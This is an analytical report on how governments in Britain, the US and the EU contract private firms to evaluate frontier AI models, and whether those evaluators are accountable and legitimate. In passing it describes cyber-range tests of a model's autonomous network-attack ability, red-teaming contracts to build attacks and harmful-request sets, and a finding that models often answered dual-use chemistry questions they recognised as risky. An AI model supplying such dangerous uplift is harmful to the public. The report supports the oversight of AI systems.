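# Accountability and legitimacy of private firms that evaluate frontier AI models for governments

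## What evaluators of AI models do, and what it means to call them accountable or legitimate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The company that builds the model, its developer, runs its own evaluations, but governments also want results from someone other than the seller. Three public bodies have this job in some form: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute), which is part of a government department; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology; and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are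 reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Agencies often hire private firms and nonprofits to design tests, run them or interpret the results. Such a firm or nonprofit is a contracted evaluator, and the public body that hires it and receives its findings is the contracting agency. A contracted evaluator is unelected and gives no orders, but a minister may decide whether to act based on its findings. This raises the question of whether the evaluator gets its authority to influence such decisions from the state that hires it, or must earn that authority by answering directly to the public.

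### From the choice of a risk to a decision

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) is a clear published example of the work. It covers a model that its developer, Anthropic, announced on 7 April 2026. Every stage of the evaluation required someone's judgement except scoring, which was close to plain measurement.

An evaluation begins with choosing a risk. AISI has tracked the hacking skill of AI models since 2023 because people there judged that cyber-attacks deserved the effort; no legal instrument required this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk or neglect the harms that most affect people.

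Someone then has to build the tasks. AISI used "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model attacks over many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Private firms help with such work. In a sales brochure, SpecterOps (2026), a security firm, quotes AISI's thanks for "designing and building the cyber ranges" behind its research on multi-step attacks. The quotation does not name The Last Ones, which is a range of this kind. Whoever builds a range decides what is in it, and AISI acknowledges that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

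The evaluator then needs access to the model. Before release, only the developer can grant it, and the two sides negotiate how long it lasts. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological capabilities, five business days with the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

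Once it has access, the evaluator tries to draw out the model's best performance, which the field calls elicitation. The result depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. In the original set-up of The Last Ones, described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testers put the model inside a standard agent program, gave it hacking tools, and had the program compress the record of earlier work so that long attempts could continue. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt. The model was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to go further with more tokens. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, measured with a budget and tools that people chose.

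Evaluators score this test by counting the steps a model completes. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Evaluators must still choose which result to emphasize. "Three in ten" and "two thirds of the way" both accurately describe Mythos Preview's runs, but would give readers rather different impressions.

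Evaluators interpret test results, deciding what they show about a model's abilities. AISI concluded that the model could, on its own, attack small and weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. AISI did not conclude from this that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. Findings also date quickly. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

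Someone then decides who can read the result. AISI published a summary, while CAISI, according to the Associated Press, stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In August 2026, Congress began to ask why CAISI had stopped.

The last step is the decision, which someone other than the evaluator usually makes. AISI used its result to urge organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. A developer might add safeguards and test again, or postpone a release. A government might respond in many ways or do nothing. By then the evaluator has already determined which risk is being considered, how serious it looks and how sure anyone can be, and an official without technical staff has few ways to revisit those questions.

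### Who hires the evaluator

The same test can take place under quite different arrangements, and public argument often runs them together.

In one arrangement, a government agency hires and pays the evaluator, sets the task and receives the findings, as when AISI had SpecterOps build cyber ranges. Contract terms vary considerably.

In another, the developer arranges the evaluation. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its internal models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) quotes the company's promise of access to model checkpoints, source code and training data. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team and can choose which employees they speak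 to. Some of the terms do limit OpenAI's control. Apollo's terms, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

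This arrangement does not depend on payment. METR, a nonprofit, says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the company controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely opts in to one.

In the remaining arrangement, the law requires an assessment and a body with a public licence carries it out. Such a body is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO), whoever pays it. American states have so far enacted these two elements separately. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, while California will designate IVOs without obliging any developer to use one. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would combine the two.

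This report is about evaluators working under government contracts. Such a contract removes the most obvious complaint against the OpenAI agreements of November 2026, that the company being evaluated picks its evaluators, but the developer still controls access. Where no law requires a developer to give access, a government's contractor also works on terms the developer has accepted, so the OpenAI agreements are useful evidence of what developers ask for when they can.

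### To whom a contracted evaluator answers

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. One can check whether an actor is accountable in this sense, which is narrower than the word's use in ordinary political talk as praise meaning little more than "responsible" or "decent".

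An evaluator that chooses to publish a report has not given account in Bovens's sense, because it was free not to. Transparency is not enough either, because a particular forum must examine the disclosed material and be able to respond. The actor need only face the possibility of consequences, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, typically exposes a failure and leaves parliament to press the minister. Accountability is also retrospective for Bovens. An agency that tells its contractor in advance which tests to run is exercising control rather than holding it to account, and control can exist without any later reckoning. Another Bovens paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, meaning a quality of conduct, from accountability as a mechanism, so a scrupulous evaluator may have the virtue without being bound by any mechanism.

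Bovens lists five types of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. The list needs some adapting for a contracted evaluator, and the developer has to be added to it.

| Forum | What it can demand of the evaluator | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting agency | Methods, logs and results, as far as the contract provides; answers to its doubts | Rejected work, withheld payment, no renewal |
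| Legislature | Testimony and documents, usually by way of the agency | Public criticism, a smaller budget, a new law |
| Courts | Evidence and a legal defence, once someone brings a case | Damages or an order |
| Developer | Correction of factual errors, protection of its secrets | A complaint to the agency, a lawsuit, less access next time |
| Profession | Adherence to shared standards, disclosure of conflicts of interest | Loss of standing among peers |
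| Public and press | An explanation, which the evaluator may refuse | Bad publicity, pressure on elected officials |

Only the agency deals with the evaluator routinely, while the legislature is further removed. Bovens describes democratic accountability as a chain in which voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each answers to the one before. A contractor adds a link at the bottom. When members of Congress wanted to know why CAISI had stopped publishing, they could ask CAISI. If a contractor had done the testing, they would ordinarily have heard its reasons second-hand.

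The developer is an unusual forum because it is the party being examined. It can fairly expect some answers from the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. But a developer that can exclude the evaluator from the next test has a stronger sanction than most others in the table, and it does not have to explain to the public how it uses that sanction.

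The profession and the public are weaker checks on evaluators in practice than in theory. Bovens had in mind doctors who face a disciplinary tribunal, but AI evaluators have a voluntary standard, AEF-1, and Kalkar and colleagues observe that bodies for accreditation and adjudication are only beginning to form. Bovens himself had doubts about citizens' panels and interest groups, since they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences.

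He also names two difficulties that bear on contracted work. An actor accountable to several forums has the "problem of many eyes": they apply different criteria and may reach different verdicts. For example, an agency may want the result quickly and in secret, while the press wants it published in full. A forum has the "problem of many hands" when it cannot tell who did what. Suppose a contractor builds a range that is too easy, an agency runs the model on it with a token budget the agency chose, and the developer supplies a checkpoint that it later replaces. The forum may then be unable to tell who should explain the misleading score. Inside a ministry, the minister customarily takes the blame for everyone below. A contractor is outside that hierarchy. It owes the agency what the contract specifies, and the contract may not require it to explain itself to anyone else.

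### What would make its authority rightful

*Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive or sociological sense, which goes back to Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe that it is and accept it accordingly. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power is justified, whatever people believe.

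Evidence on the first sense is mixed. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about catastrophe from AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey from the nonprofit Fathom, which found that 56 percent of Americans would trust independent subject-matter experts to make AI guardrails. But Fathom campaigns for IVOs, and people can trust independent experts in general while distrusting the particular ones available. Neither finding settles whether an evaluator has a right to its influence.

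The normative question arises even though an evaluator commands nobody, and the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which the encyclopedia summarises, suggests why. For Raz, an authority gives people reasons that replace their own weighing of the matter. A finding works in much this way on an official who cannot examine the model, because the official adopts it in place of their own judgement. Raz holds that authority is normally justified when people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they follow it than if they decide for themselves. That could well be true of an official who relies on a competent evaluator, but the official needs some way to know that the evaluator is competent.

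A second approach, from political science, classifies legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input and output legitimacy, and Schmidt added throughput legitimacy in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, chiefly through elections and representatives. Output legitimacy depends on whether policies solve the problems they address. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process between the two: its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

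Input, throughput and output legitimacy were all devised for governments, and for the European Union in particular, so they have to be adapted somewhat to apply to a contractor. Input legitimacy concerns who authorised the evaluator. Since a firm has no voters, its authorisation can only come through an agency that answers to elected people. Throughput legitimacy concerns how the firm chooses its methods, what it discloses and whose views it hears. Output legitimacy concerns whether its evaluations help anyone to prevent harm, which is hard to observe because success means that the harm does not occur.

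Schmidt also argues that good results can partly make up for thin participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that a good process makes up for neither and a bad one damages both. Immaculate paperwork doesn't help a firm if its tests miss the danger or if nobody with the authority to request them did so. One concealed conflict of interest, however, would cast doubt on even sound tests and a proper mandate. Schmidt counts accountability as one component of throughput (the quality of the process), as does *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019), so accountability is only part of legitimacy.

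Two invented examples show that an evaluator's accountability and legitimacy can differ. In the first, a ministry hires a firm to test models for their political leanings, although the legislature has forbidden the ministry to spend money on this. The firm hands over its logs, answers every question from officials and forfeits part of its fee for a late report. It is fully accountable to the ministry, but its work is not rightfully authorised. In the second, the legislature, after open debate, appoints a university laboratory to test whether models help people make biological weapons. The tests are sound and the public trusts them, but the statute gives nobody the power to question or dismiss the laboratory, so it is accountable to no one. Schmidt would count that as a defect of throughput, so the laboratory's legitimacy is incomplete, but it plainly has more than the firm does.

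An evaluating body can even lose acceptance when it has to answer to an additional forum. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that staff at the US center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared findings might be softened in deference to the industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money.

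People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about contracted evaluators, broadly taking one of three views. The first is that the contract passes on the state's authority. This gives the evaluator derived legitimacy, meaning that it may act because a legitimate public body gave it the task and controls it. The second is that evaluators need public accountability of their own, because the agency may be unable to check their work and commercial ties may bias it. The third is that the state should test the models itself, because public servants should make judgements this important.

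## Which private evaluators governments have hired, and on what terms

All three views rest on assumptions about what governments ask of the evaluators they hire, how they choose them, and what they can do if the work is bad. These assumptions can be checked against the contracts. British award notices are the most useful because they usually give the supplier, the sum, the dates and the procedure. European announcements give more detail about the work but less about the terms. The best-known arrangement in the United States is not a purchase.

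### How Britain chose its suppliers

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that AISI belongs to, signed a £487,325 contract with Faculty, a London AI company, on 5 September 2023, shortly before AISI was created. DSIT held no competition. Its award notice, *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), describes the work only as "AI Safety Research Services - Link to a unique capability Faculty have". Procurement law allowed a direct award where competition was absent for technical reasons, and DSIT used that exception on the grounds that only Faculty could supply the services. The notice does not identify the capability, so readers cannot tell from it whether another firm had it too. DSIT also named itself as the body that would review the award.

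DSIT gave the same reason on 2 October 2025 when it hired SaferAI, a Paris organisation that works on AI governance and risk modelling. According to DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the price was £63,542.92 for a review of AISI's own risk assessment methods. The contract is unusual because AISI was the agency being reviewed, and its parent ministry chose and paid the reviewer. This is a sensible way to get advice, but it is weaker as a check on AISI because the organisation under review had a large say in who reviewed it, a weakness critics also found in OpenAI's agreements of November 2026.

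Most of the British money was spent through a different system, called a dynamic purchasing system. The government sets up a list of approved suppliers in a field such as AI, and a department can hold a quick competition among them or buy directly from one. Each purchase from the list is known as a "call-off".

The largest call-off went to Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a research nonprofit, on 1 July 2025. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 competing tenders, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. Quality counted for 70 percent of the marks, price for 20 and social value for 10. The notice lists an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million, with no explanation for the doubling. It also classes the award as one made "without prior publication of a call for competition", the same heading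 that appears on Faculty's uncontested award of 2023, so counting contracts under that heading would not give an accurate number of uncontested awards.

Rethink Priorities' duties are much less clear. The contract's title limits the work to cyber and autonomous capabilities (what a model can do when it acts without supervision). Beyond that, DSIT wanted "high quality research and evaluations" to support decision-makers. That description could cover a supplier that only builds tests to AISI's design or one that also interprets the results, which would have far more influence.

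AISI has also hired an intermediary between itself and outside evaluators. DSIT paid Smarter Society, a small British supplier, £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations between 21 October 2024 and 31 March 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The aim was to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". Given its size and the five-month term, the sum presumably included the payments to evaluators, but DSIT did not break it down or name the recipients. DSIT published the award notice on 9 October 2025, six months after the contract ended.

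A second contract for Faculty and one for a security firm called Pattern Labs bring the British total to about £8.6 million, and Rethink Priorities accounts for more than half of it. The list is incomplete, since AISI has also used other suppliers, such as SpecterOps for its cyber ranges. Even so, the Associated Press's comparison of budgets implies that AISI has around $80 million a year, so these contracts are a small part of its spending. AISI uses contractors for particular skills and extra capacity, not to do its whole job.

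### What a British contract requires

Faculty's second contract is easier to examine because its order form is public. It ran from 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 and cost £298,630, near the bottom of the £298,000 to £900,000 range that DSIT (2024) had given. Faculty had to "map the attack surfaces, attack vectors, and system safeguards" of selected closed-source AI systems, whose inner workings the developers keep private. This meant listing where and how an attacker could get at each system, and which defences stood in the way. AISI would use the results in its own models of how criminals might abuse AI. On this description, Faculty gathered evidence and left the verdict to AISI, although any line of attack that Faculty missed would also have been missing from AISI's models.

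The AI Safety Institute's order form, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), is short because it takes most of its terms from other documents. If any of the documents conflict, the order form prevails, followed by the definitions, a group of schedules, the Core Terms of the Crown Commercial Service (the government's central purchasing body), and a schedule on corporate social responsibility. Faculty's tender ranks last, except that any part giving the buyer a better commercial position, as judged by the buyer, outranks everything else. No other terms of Faculty's apply.

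The state wrote the contract documents, and Faculty could only accept or reject them. When OpenAI arranges an assessment, by contrast, the evaluator has to negotiate the right to publish or to speak to employees. This supports the idea that a public contract puts a public body in charge, at least formally.

The schedules cover much of what an agency would need to hold a supplier to account, including transparency reports, key staff, subcontractors, the supply chain, commercially sensitive information, insurance and rectification plans for correcting failures. However, some of the usual sanctions are missing. The form marks service credits (deductions from the fee for poor service), a guarantee and additional insurance as "not applicable". If Faculty's survey had been late or thin, AISI would have had to rely on the rectification schedule and any remedies in the Core Terms.

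The form has "None" under special terms, so AISI and Faculty added no clause there for the risks specific to evaluation, such as a supplier that also works for a developer whose system it is studying, or one that finds something alarming and wants to publish it. Any rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping, audit or freedom of information have to come from the Core Terms or the schedules, most of which are standard documents for government purchases of AI. Standard clauses can be strict, but they were written to cover every kind of AI purchase, from chatbots to fraud detection. Evaluation raises at least one problem that those other purchases don't, because the supplier may depend on the goodwill of the company it is examining.

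The limit on liability works in the same way. The AI Safety Institute's form refers to clause 11.2 of the Core Terms and gives the estimated first-year charges, £298,630, for use in calculating the limit. The form contains no cap of its own, and nothing suggests that the parties based one on the consequences of a wrong finding.

The form also lists two key subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group Ltd and Tulpa Limited, without indicating which parts of the survey they would do. Bovens's problem of many hands arises even in a contract worth less than £300,000. AISI could presumably find out who did what, since there are schedules on key staff and subcontractors, but a member of Parliament with only the form could not. The public copy also omits the names of the people in charge on both sides.

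Pattern Labs, which now calls itself Irregular, signed a contract worth almost £460,000 in 2024. PublicTechnology, a trade news site that quoted the contract at length, reported an initial term of six months from 17 September, with a possible three-month extension. The firm had to develop new attacks on AI systems, defences against those attacks and experiments to test both. It also had to write sets of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. The systems included Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and the one behind ChatGPT.

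The contract limited the work to attacks that get a model to help with seriously harmful tasks, such as developing weapons, committing fraud or interfering in elections. It excluded more common attacks, such as those that interrupt a service or steal users' data. AISI chose which risk to study but gave Pattern Labs a good deal of freedom in how to study it. In the first month, the firm would consult AISI's researchers and then present a plan with its own methodology for discovering attacks. After that, it would deliver code, data and reports continuously and meet an AISI researcher weekly for feedback.

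A weekly meeting allows AISI to supervise the work much more closely than reading a final report would. A researcher who sees the attacks as they arrive can question a weak one before it reaches a finding. But after six months of feedback, it would be hard to tell whether a poor choice of attacks was the firm's mistake or the researcher's, and both would have a reason to defend the result. In Bovens's terms, the arrangement provides strong control but weaker accountability, because the person who would judge the work has helped to shape it.

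### The European Union's six lots

The AI Office has bought help on a larger scale. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice that shares its title with the law, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control over AI systems; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, meaning harms to society broadly. The sixth is for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing models as agents, that is, on tasks that take many steps and involve using tools.

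Before the tender opened, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total at €9,080,000, with lots ranging from €1.08 million for the agent-testing software to €2 million for cyber offence. A copy of the July 2025 call on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lists an estimated total of €9.33 million and a deadline of 25 August.

For each of the five risks, the contractor and the AI Office first organise workshops to produce a model of the risk, scenarios in which it could occur, and thresholds to guide later evaluations. The contractor then builds new tests and fits existing public ones into the same framework. It writes a standard procedure for assessing risk and a template for reporting it. On request, it does more complex work, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and uplift studies, which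 measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. It also briefs the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards. The scope varies somewhat from lot to lot.

This gives a European contractor a part in nearly every stage of an evaluation. Its role in setting thresholds matters most, because a test score means little to an official until someone has decided which scores are worrying, and the contractor helps decide that before it builds the test. AI Office staff also attend the workshops and don't have to accept the contractor's suggestions. How much they push back will depend on how well they understand the subject, and the office wanted help because its understanding was limited.

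The stakes are also higher than in Britain, where AISI used its Mythos Preview result to give advice. The Commission sought this assistance for enforcement, and under the Act it can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. A contractor's work could therefore become part of the case against a company's product.

The new tests are to be "private to the Commission", for a good technical reason. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, so a published test may end up in the training data and inflate the model's score. But secrecy also removes the easiest outside check, since researchers cannot look for mistakes in questions they have never seen. The tests are also not fully private, because the contractor that wrote them knows what is in them.

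FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners in the three-year project, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The group will supply threat models and benchmarks and assess frontier models. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

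SecureBio (2026) says that for its share of the CBRN work it will adapt existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones for threats that current tests miss, and build the infrastructure to run them. It will also measure how well human experts do on the same tests. Statements such as "the model outperforms most virologists" depend on that comparison, and so on which virologists took the test and how hard they tried.

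A group led by Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, won the sociotechnical lot. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) lists TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford as collaborators. The work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028 and includes a "technical compliance toolkit" and evaluations on request. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose models, so it has helped both to write guidance for developers and to design tools to check them.

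Several of these organisations appear more than once. SaferAI reviewed AISI's methods and is a partner in the CBRN lot. SecureBio works for the Commission and has received an award from the American government. The pool of organisations with the right skills is evidently small. Agreement between two governments about a model is therefore less reassuring, because both may have relied on the same evaluator's tests and been misled by the same flaw.

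The tender notice contains no rules on conflicts of interest. Public buyers often put such rules in the detailed specifications or the contract instead, so contractors may still be bound by them. The notice alone does not show whether a contractor is allowed to work for a developer while helping the AI Office assess that developer's model.

The Commission apparently doesn't regard these contracts as sufficient. In a July 2026 plan on AI and cybersecurity, it promised to help set up an EU evaluation capacity that would strengthen outside assessment and support the AI Office (European Commission, 2026).

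### The American agreements

SecureBio's American award came from CAISI. In announcing its European work, SecureBio mentioned the award without giving a sum, date or procedure.

CAISI's arrangement with Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, has had much more attention. In February 2025, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute, it chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. The two would write the criteria together, and Scale's research laboratory would lead the company's work. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, the tests would cover areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer could have its model tested once and choose to share the results with AI safety institutes around the world.

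So the developer decided whether the government would see a result. Companies had reason to share only good scores, which would have given officials a flattering picture of the industry. Scale presented the scheme as a service to developers and a saving for governments, which would otherwise have to build their own testing capacity. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the scheme falls short of a government obtaining independent findings for its own use.

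There is no sign that the government paid Scale for this work. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (CAISSI is the center's new abbreviation) identified the arrangement as a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. A federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA, but the law does not let it give money to its partner. Scale is therefore not a contracted evaluator in the strict sense. The agency can end the partnership or decline to use the results, but it has no payment to withhold.

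By October 2026 the partnership had produced DualChem, which differed from the service Scale had announced. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Experts selected the questions, evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, and Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. When models recognised that a question might have a harmful use, they still answered it in most cases.

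Max Fenkell, who heads Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, which is the usual account of how such work is divided. But Scale, which had helped to build the government-backed test, announced the findings after CAISI had stopped publishing its own reports. The company therefore gave the first public interpretation of the results.

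In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited proposals for a "harness", a standard system into which officials could plug any company's AI model. Michael Peck, a defence journalist, reported that it had to run automated attacks on models, simulate damaged networks and compare people working with AI against people or AI working alone. It also had to favour no particular vendor. Officials could then run tests without calling in a contractor each time. The supplier would still have some influence, because the agencies also wanted benchmarks that establish what counts as a good score.

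Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, goes furthest in keeping the judgement inside government. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consultative role.

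The order does not mention outside evaluators. Its "trusted partners" are organisations that would get early access to a model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and they have no role in testing. Agencies could presumably still hire contractors under their ordinary powers, since the order doesn't forbid it. Those contractors would work inside a classified process, and officials would share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

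Developers take part voluntarily. They may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and the relevant section of the order cannot be used to authorize compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

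American agencies can arrange in advance for a contractor's AI evaluations to be published. In December 2026 the Food and Drug Administration hired ECRI, a nonprofit that tests medical equipment, to monitor AI-enabled medical devices in hospitals and to test some of them itself. According to ECRI (2026), both its monitoring tool and its evaluation reports will be public. Publication is much easier for medical devices than for frontier models, because a report on a frontier model could help someone attack a network.

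### Who sets the test and who decides

The table compares the main arrangements. "Who gets the result" means who receives or controls it. That party may not legally own the result, because ownership depends on each contract's intellectual property terms.

| Arrangement | Who sets the test | Who runs it | Who gets the result | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, UK, 2024 | AISI sets the task | Faculty and two subcontractors carry out the survey | AISI | AISI |
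| Pattern Labs, UK, 2024 | AISI chooses the risk; the firm proposes methods | Pattern Labs | AISI, week by week | AISI |
| Evaluation fund, UK, 2024–25 | Outside evaluators write tests for AISI's suite | AISI, once a test is in its suite | AISI | AISI |
| Rethink Priorities UK, from 2025 | AISI sets the field; the notice does not divide the rest | AISI, with the contractor's support | AISI | The decision-makers whom AISI advises |
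| AI Office lots, EU, from 2026 | Contractors and the AI Office, in joint workshops | Contractors on request, or the AI Office with their tools | The Commission | The Commission |
| Scale AI service, US, as announced in 2025 | Scale and CAISI jointly | Scale | The developer, which may share it | The developer, unless it shares the result |
| DualChem, US, 2026 | The government chooses chemistry; Scale develops the test with CAISI | Scale | Scale, which announced the findings | The government |
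| Executive Order 14409, US, 2026 | Three federal departments | The order assigns the process to agencies and mentions no contractor | The government, which may share it with developers and researchers | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered" |

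## The view that the contract passes on the authority of the state

When a ministry wants to know whether a bridge is safe, it hires an engineer, and nobody asks who elected the engineer. Some people see AI evaluation in the same way. The agency has a public job to do, the contractor helps with it, and officials remain responsible for what they do with the answer. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

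1. The agency has lawful authority to find out what frontier models can do, and to act or give advice on the answer.
2. The evaluator works to a standard that the agency has set. It does not decide which risks matter or how much risk is too much.
3. The evaluator's findings change nothing until an official decides to act on them.
4. The agency can check the work, reject it and dismiss the evaluator, so officials are responsible if they rely on it.
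5. Officials answer to a legislature, and the legislature answers to voters.
6. Anyone who helps a legitimate authority on these terms is using that authority's power and has none of their own to justify.

On this view, a contracted evaluator needs no mandate of its own, because its influence is legitimate whenever the agency's use of the evaluator is legitimate.

Supporters can add that a separate mandate might do harm. Suppose an evaluator had a board of public representatives and a statutory right to issue verdicts. A minister who disagreed with a verdict would face a rival that also claimed to act for the public, and after a disaster each could blame the other. If the evaluator's authority comes only from the state, the minister is clearly responsible. This helps to solve Bovens's problem of many hands.

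Derived legitimacy depends on the first four steps, which are factual claims that may be true of one contract and false of another. An agency without lawful authority has none to pass on, as with the invented ministry that tested models for political leanings against the legislature's orders. An evaluator that sets the standard is choosing how much danger the public should accept, which no voter or representative asked it to do. If a finding takes effect automatically, the evaluator has made the decision and the official merely announces it. If the agency cannot check the work or dismiss the evaluator, officials must answer to the legislature for a judgement they had no real chance to question.

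### The European Union's statute

The EU AI Act comes close to writing this view into law. *Article 88* gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, *Article 89* adds a power to monitor whether developers comply, in force from 2 August 2026. A company that builds products on someone else's model may lodge a reasoned complaint against the model's developer.

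*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office, after consulting a board of the member states, to evaluate a model if the information it has obtained from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model "on its behalf". These experts therefore use the Commission's power to examine a developer for the length of the task, and have no such power of their own.

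Under *Article 93*, also on the European Commission's website, the Commission, not the expert, decides whether to request action from a developer. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may request that the developer reduce it. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August. It lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts it, and anything else the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that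 would reveal what the testers did. No such power backed SecureBio, which got four of the five days it was promised with OpenAI's Astra.

The Act requires experts to have relevant expertise, be independent of any AI provider, and be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. To judge independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider earlier appointments by the Commission and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Because the Commission weighs these factors, a recent contract with a developer would not automatically disqualify a firm.

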